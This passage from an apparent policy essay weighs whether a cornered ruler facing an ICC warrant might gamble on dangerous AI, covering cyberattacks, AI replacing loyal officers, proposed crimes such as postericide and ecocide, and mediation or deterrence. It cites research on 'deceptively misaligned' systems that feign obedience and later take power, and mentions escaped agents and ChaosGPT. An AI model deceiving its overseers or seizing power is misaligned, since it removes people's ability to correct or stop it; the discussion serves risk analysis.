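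A ruler at war could still do damage with an older model. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. But attacks on browsers would not have stopped the aircraft bombing Gaddafi's forces, and the governments sending those aircraft would have had newer AI systems than his. It is generous to assume that an AI system would double the chance of winning for a ruler in his position. That assumption is more plausible for a ruler fighting poorly equipped rebels without foreign help.

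The ruler would also need computers. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep advanced AI chips from "small pariah states" as well as terrorists, by tracking shipments and building location checks into the chips. That could stop him from running thousands of copies of a large model. It would be less useful against a single copy of a small one, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware catch up with the best systems within a year.

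The rulers with the best access to AI are usually not in danger of losing power. Putin's government can build or buy far more AI than Gaddafi's could have, but nobody is about to overthrow Putin. The more dangerous case would be a technically advanced state whose ruler is suddenly at risk of being overthrown.

### Officers who could remove him or stop the system

Omar al-Bashir fell because his generals turned on him. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could free rulers from this danger. A dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but he might eventually replace them with AI systems loyal only to him. That would require far more capable AI than existed when the report appeared, including robots able to do a soldier's job.

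If a ruler could do this, a warrant would be less likely to bring him down. In an earlier variation on the example, a ruler left because a warrant had made his officers desert. A ruler who no longer needs officers keeps his original chance of winning, and the warrant still makes exile unsafe, so he stays. This would give him a reason to start replacing people long before any crisis.

A leader who replaced his officers with AI systems would take on another danger, because the officers who could remove him are also the people who could shut down a system that stopped obeying. Forethought considers leaders who unknowingly rely on "deceptively misaligned" systems, which appear obedient but have other goals. It expects that a coup using such systems might succeed for a while, until the systems took power themselves. A ruler who trusts nobody around him should worry about this too, though he may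 trust a machine that seems loyal more than a general who does.

Fully replacing human troops is a distant prospect, but a leader might not need to. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out, so a small automated force might be enough to protect a palace.

For now, people have to install an AI system, keep its computers running and connect it to weapons. Any of them could refuse or quietly do the job badly. An engineer or drone commander who has committed no crime has more to lose from taking part than a president who is already under a warrant.

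### How much time he has and what he would know

Ben Ali fell within weeks and Gaddafi within months. A ruler can't rebuild an army around AI in that time, and he would struggle to test a new system properly. In his last weeks, he could perhaps order a cyberattack or release an AI agent (a system that acts by itself) with no safeguards.

Hendrycks and colleagues think one person who released a sufficiently capable agent could cause a loss of control. They mention ChaosGPT, an early agent that someone instructed to cause harm, as a failed attempt. Even a much more capable agent might do little to help a ruler win a civil war. A losing ruler might mainly use it to threaten foreign governments into ending their help for his enemies or offering him refuge.

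A ruler who has been under a warrant for years has more time to prepare. Bashir's ten years under one would have been long enough to buy equipment, train staff and test a system. But Forethought warns that competition between states could push militaries to adopt AI without adequate safeguards, so extra time doesn't guarantee more caution.

Forethought thinks people are less likely to use an AI system for a coup if it is obviously misaligned. But if the misalignment is hidden, a leader facing an ICC warrant may think he is simply adopting a useful weapon. A secure leader could make the same mistake, so the warrant would explain less of the decision.

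Good tests could help a ruler who does not know a system is dangerous, provided he believes the results. But his engineers may be afraid to report a failure, and he will distrust warnings from governments that want him gone. Tests would do much less to stop a ruler who understands the danger and has decided he has nothing to lose, though his officers might still act on the results.

### Making reckless AI use an international crime

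The International Criminal Court could already charge a ruler who deliberately used an AI system to attack civilians. But reckless use of AI is not among the crimes it can try, so a ruler who risked a catastrophe that never happened probably could not be charged.

To close this gap, the philosopher Catriona McKinnon proposes a crime of "postericide" in *Endangering humanity* (2017). She defines it as intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity", and lists AI among the technologies that could cause such a catastrophe. As with drunk driving, someone could be guilty of postericide without having harmed anyone. McKinnon says that international criminal law has no precedent for an offence of endangerment, and that all its existing crimes require intention.

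The crime must include recklessness to cover a desperate ruler, because he wants to win the war and does not intend to destroy humanity. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a narrower crime of "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity, which would not apply to him.

Even postericide might not cover most AI gambles. An escaped system that disabled one country's power grid would be a disaster, but it would not bring humanity near extinction. McKinnon also adopts the philosopher Henry Shue's test for when it is right to act on a danger of unknown probability. One condition is that people understand well how the harm would happen. She concedes that technological catastrophes are less well understood than environmental ones, so a defendant could argue that his use of AI does not meet this condition.

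A more modest law could focus on the damage. In *When a state decides it can't win, it begins to punish civilians*, Shinge (2026) interviews David Crane, the prosecutor who charged Charles Taylor. Crane proposes making the deliberate, large-scale destruction of civilian infrastructure a crime called "Mass Destruction". It could cover a losing ruler's attack on power grids or water systems, whether he used missiles or AI, but it would not cover an accident.

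Another proposed crime, ecocide, is defined in a way that might cover some accidents. The American Society of International Law reports that legal experts defined it as "unlawful or wanton acts" committed by someone who knows that severe environmental damage is substantially likely. An AI offence defined the same way would be easier to apply than postericide. But a court might not consider a 5% risk "substantially likely", and a ruler could protect himself by making sure nobody told him the odds.

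Any such change would be slow. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute in September 2024, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, but the court still has jurisdiction over only four crimes. Pearce (2025), in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, recommends the ICC as a model for enforcing limits on AI development, but thinks states are unlikely to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court.

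If states did create the crime, it could deter rulers early on but trap them in office later, as the threat of prosecution may already do with massacres. The table shows this for a ruler who, unlike the one in the main example, can still flee if an AI gamble fails. It uses the same values for power, exile and a trial as that example.

| The ruler's situation | Exile now is worth | Exile after a failed gamble is worth | He gambles if its chance of success is above |
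|---|---|---|---|
| Not wanted, and reckless AI use is no crime | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Not wanted, but reckless AI use would make him wanted | 0.48 | 0.26 | 30% |
| Already wanted for other crimes | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0% |
| Already wanted, but offered a safer refuge if he leaves the system unused | 0.38 | 0.26 | 16% |

Safe exile encourages the gamble if the ruler would have time to escape after it failed. The new crime would make exile less safe for a ruler who is not yet wanted, but it would do little to deter one who is already wanted, as is also the case with massacres.

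McKinnon also objects that people engaged in dangerous conduct might go to great lengths to hide it, which could increase the danger, and that the new crime might weaken an already fragile system of international law.

### What prosecutors and mediators could do

In the last row of the table, mediators offer the wanted ruler a refuge that he thinks is 70% safe, on condition that he leaves without using the AI system. He then has something to lose again, so he gambles only if the chance of success is at least 16%. The offer would not have this effect if it stayed open whatever he did.

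The leader would have to believe both that the refuge would last and that mediators would withdraw it if he used the AI system. He may doubt that it would last, and he may also doubt that they would withdraw it, because his use of the system would make them even more anxious to have him gone.

Mediators could ask a leader to hand over his AI system before he leaves, but they could not easily check that he had done so, because he could keep a copy of an open-weight model on a disk or download it again. Inspectors would do better to secure the computers and any weapons connected to them. They would also have to secure any tools or data his staff had added, which might be harder to replace than the model.

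The prosecutor has less to offer the ruler, but he can focus on the people around the ruler, who usually have more to lose. Existing law allows him to investigate anyone who helps an AI system attack civilians, and he could warn commanders, engineers and suppliers that he will do so. The warning would work badly if they concluded that they were all guilty already and had to stand by the ruler.

Foreign governments could also make the gamble less likely to succeed. In the main example, if better defences cut the leader's chance of winning with the AI system from 30% to 25%, he leaves even though exile is only 40% safe. To get the same result by making exile safer, they would have to convince him that it was more than 50% safe. They can repair software and protect power grids whether or not he trusts them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger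 and Mueller, 2026) makes a similar case for resilience in the rivalry between great powers.

Hendrycks and colleagues favour deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that endangers them. A ruler who expects to lose everything has little reason to fear such a threat, though sabotage could still stop him if it destroyed his computers. Sabotage would work best against a large data centre and poorly against a model running on scattered machines.

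Deterrence of this kind could also make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that it could escalate into military conflict, and that it would become very unstable if AI projects could resist cyberattacks, leaving missiles as the only way to stop them. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine whether states might go to war to keep advanced AI from their rivals. A cornered ruler who expected such an attack would have a reason to use his AI system before he lost it.

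Opponents of any deal will object that leniency rewards threats. If one ruler obtained a safe retirement by threatening to release a dangerous AI system, others would want such a system for the same purpose. In the model by Larcom and colleagues, some rulers use extra violence to get a better offer of exile. Making an AI threat would be easier than using violence, and foreign governments might not be able to tell whether the ruler was bluffing.

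Suppose a concession removes a 5% risk of a disaster that would kill a million people, which saves 50,000 lives on average. If three other rulers copied the tactic and each created a 2% risk of the same disaster, they would cause 60,000 deaths on average, more than the concession prevented. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the calculation leaves out any atrocities that other rulers might commit because they expected leniency.

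Mediators could reduce this problem by offering a losing ruler refuge before he threatens anything, and on the same terms whether or not he has an AI system. He would then gain nothing by acquiring one to bargain with. The mediators would still be letting a man accused of mass killing retire in comfort, and his victims would have good reason to object.
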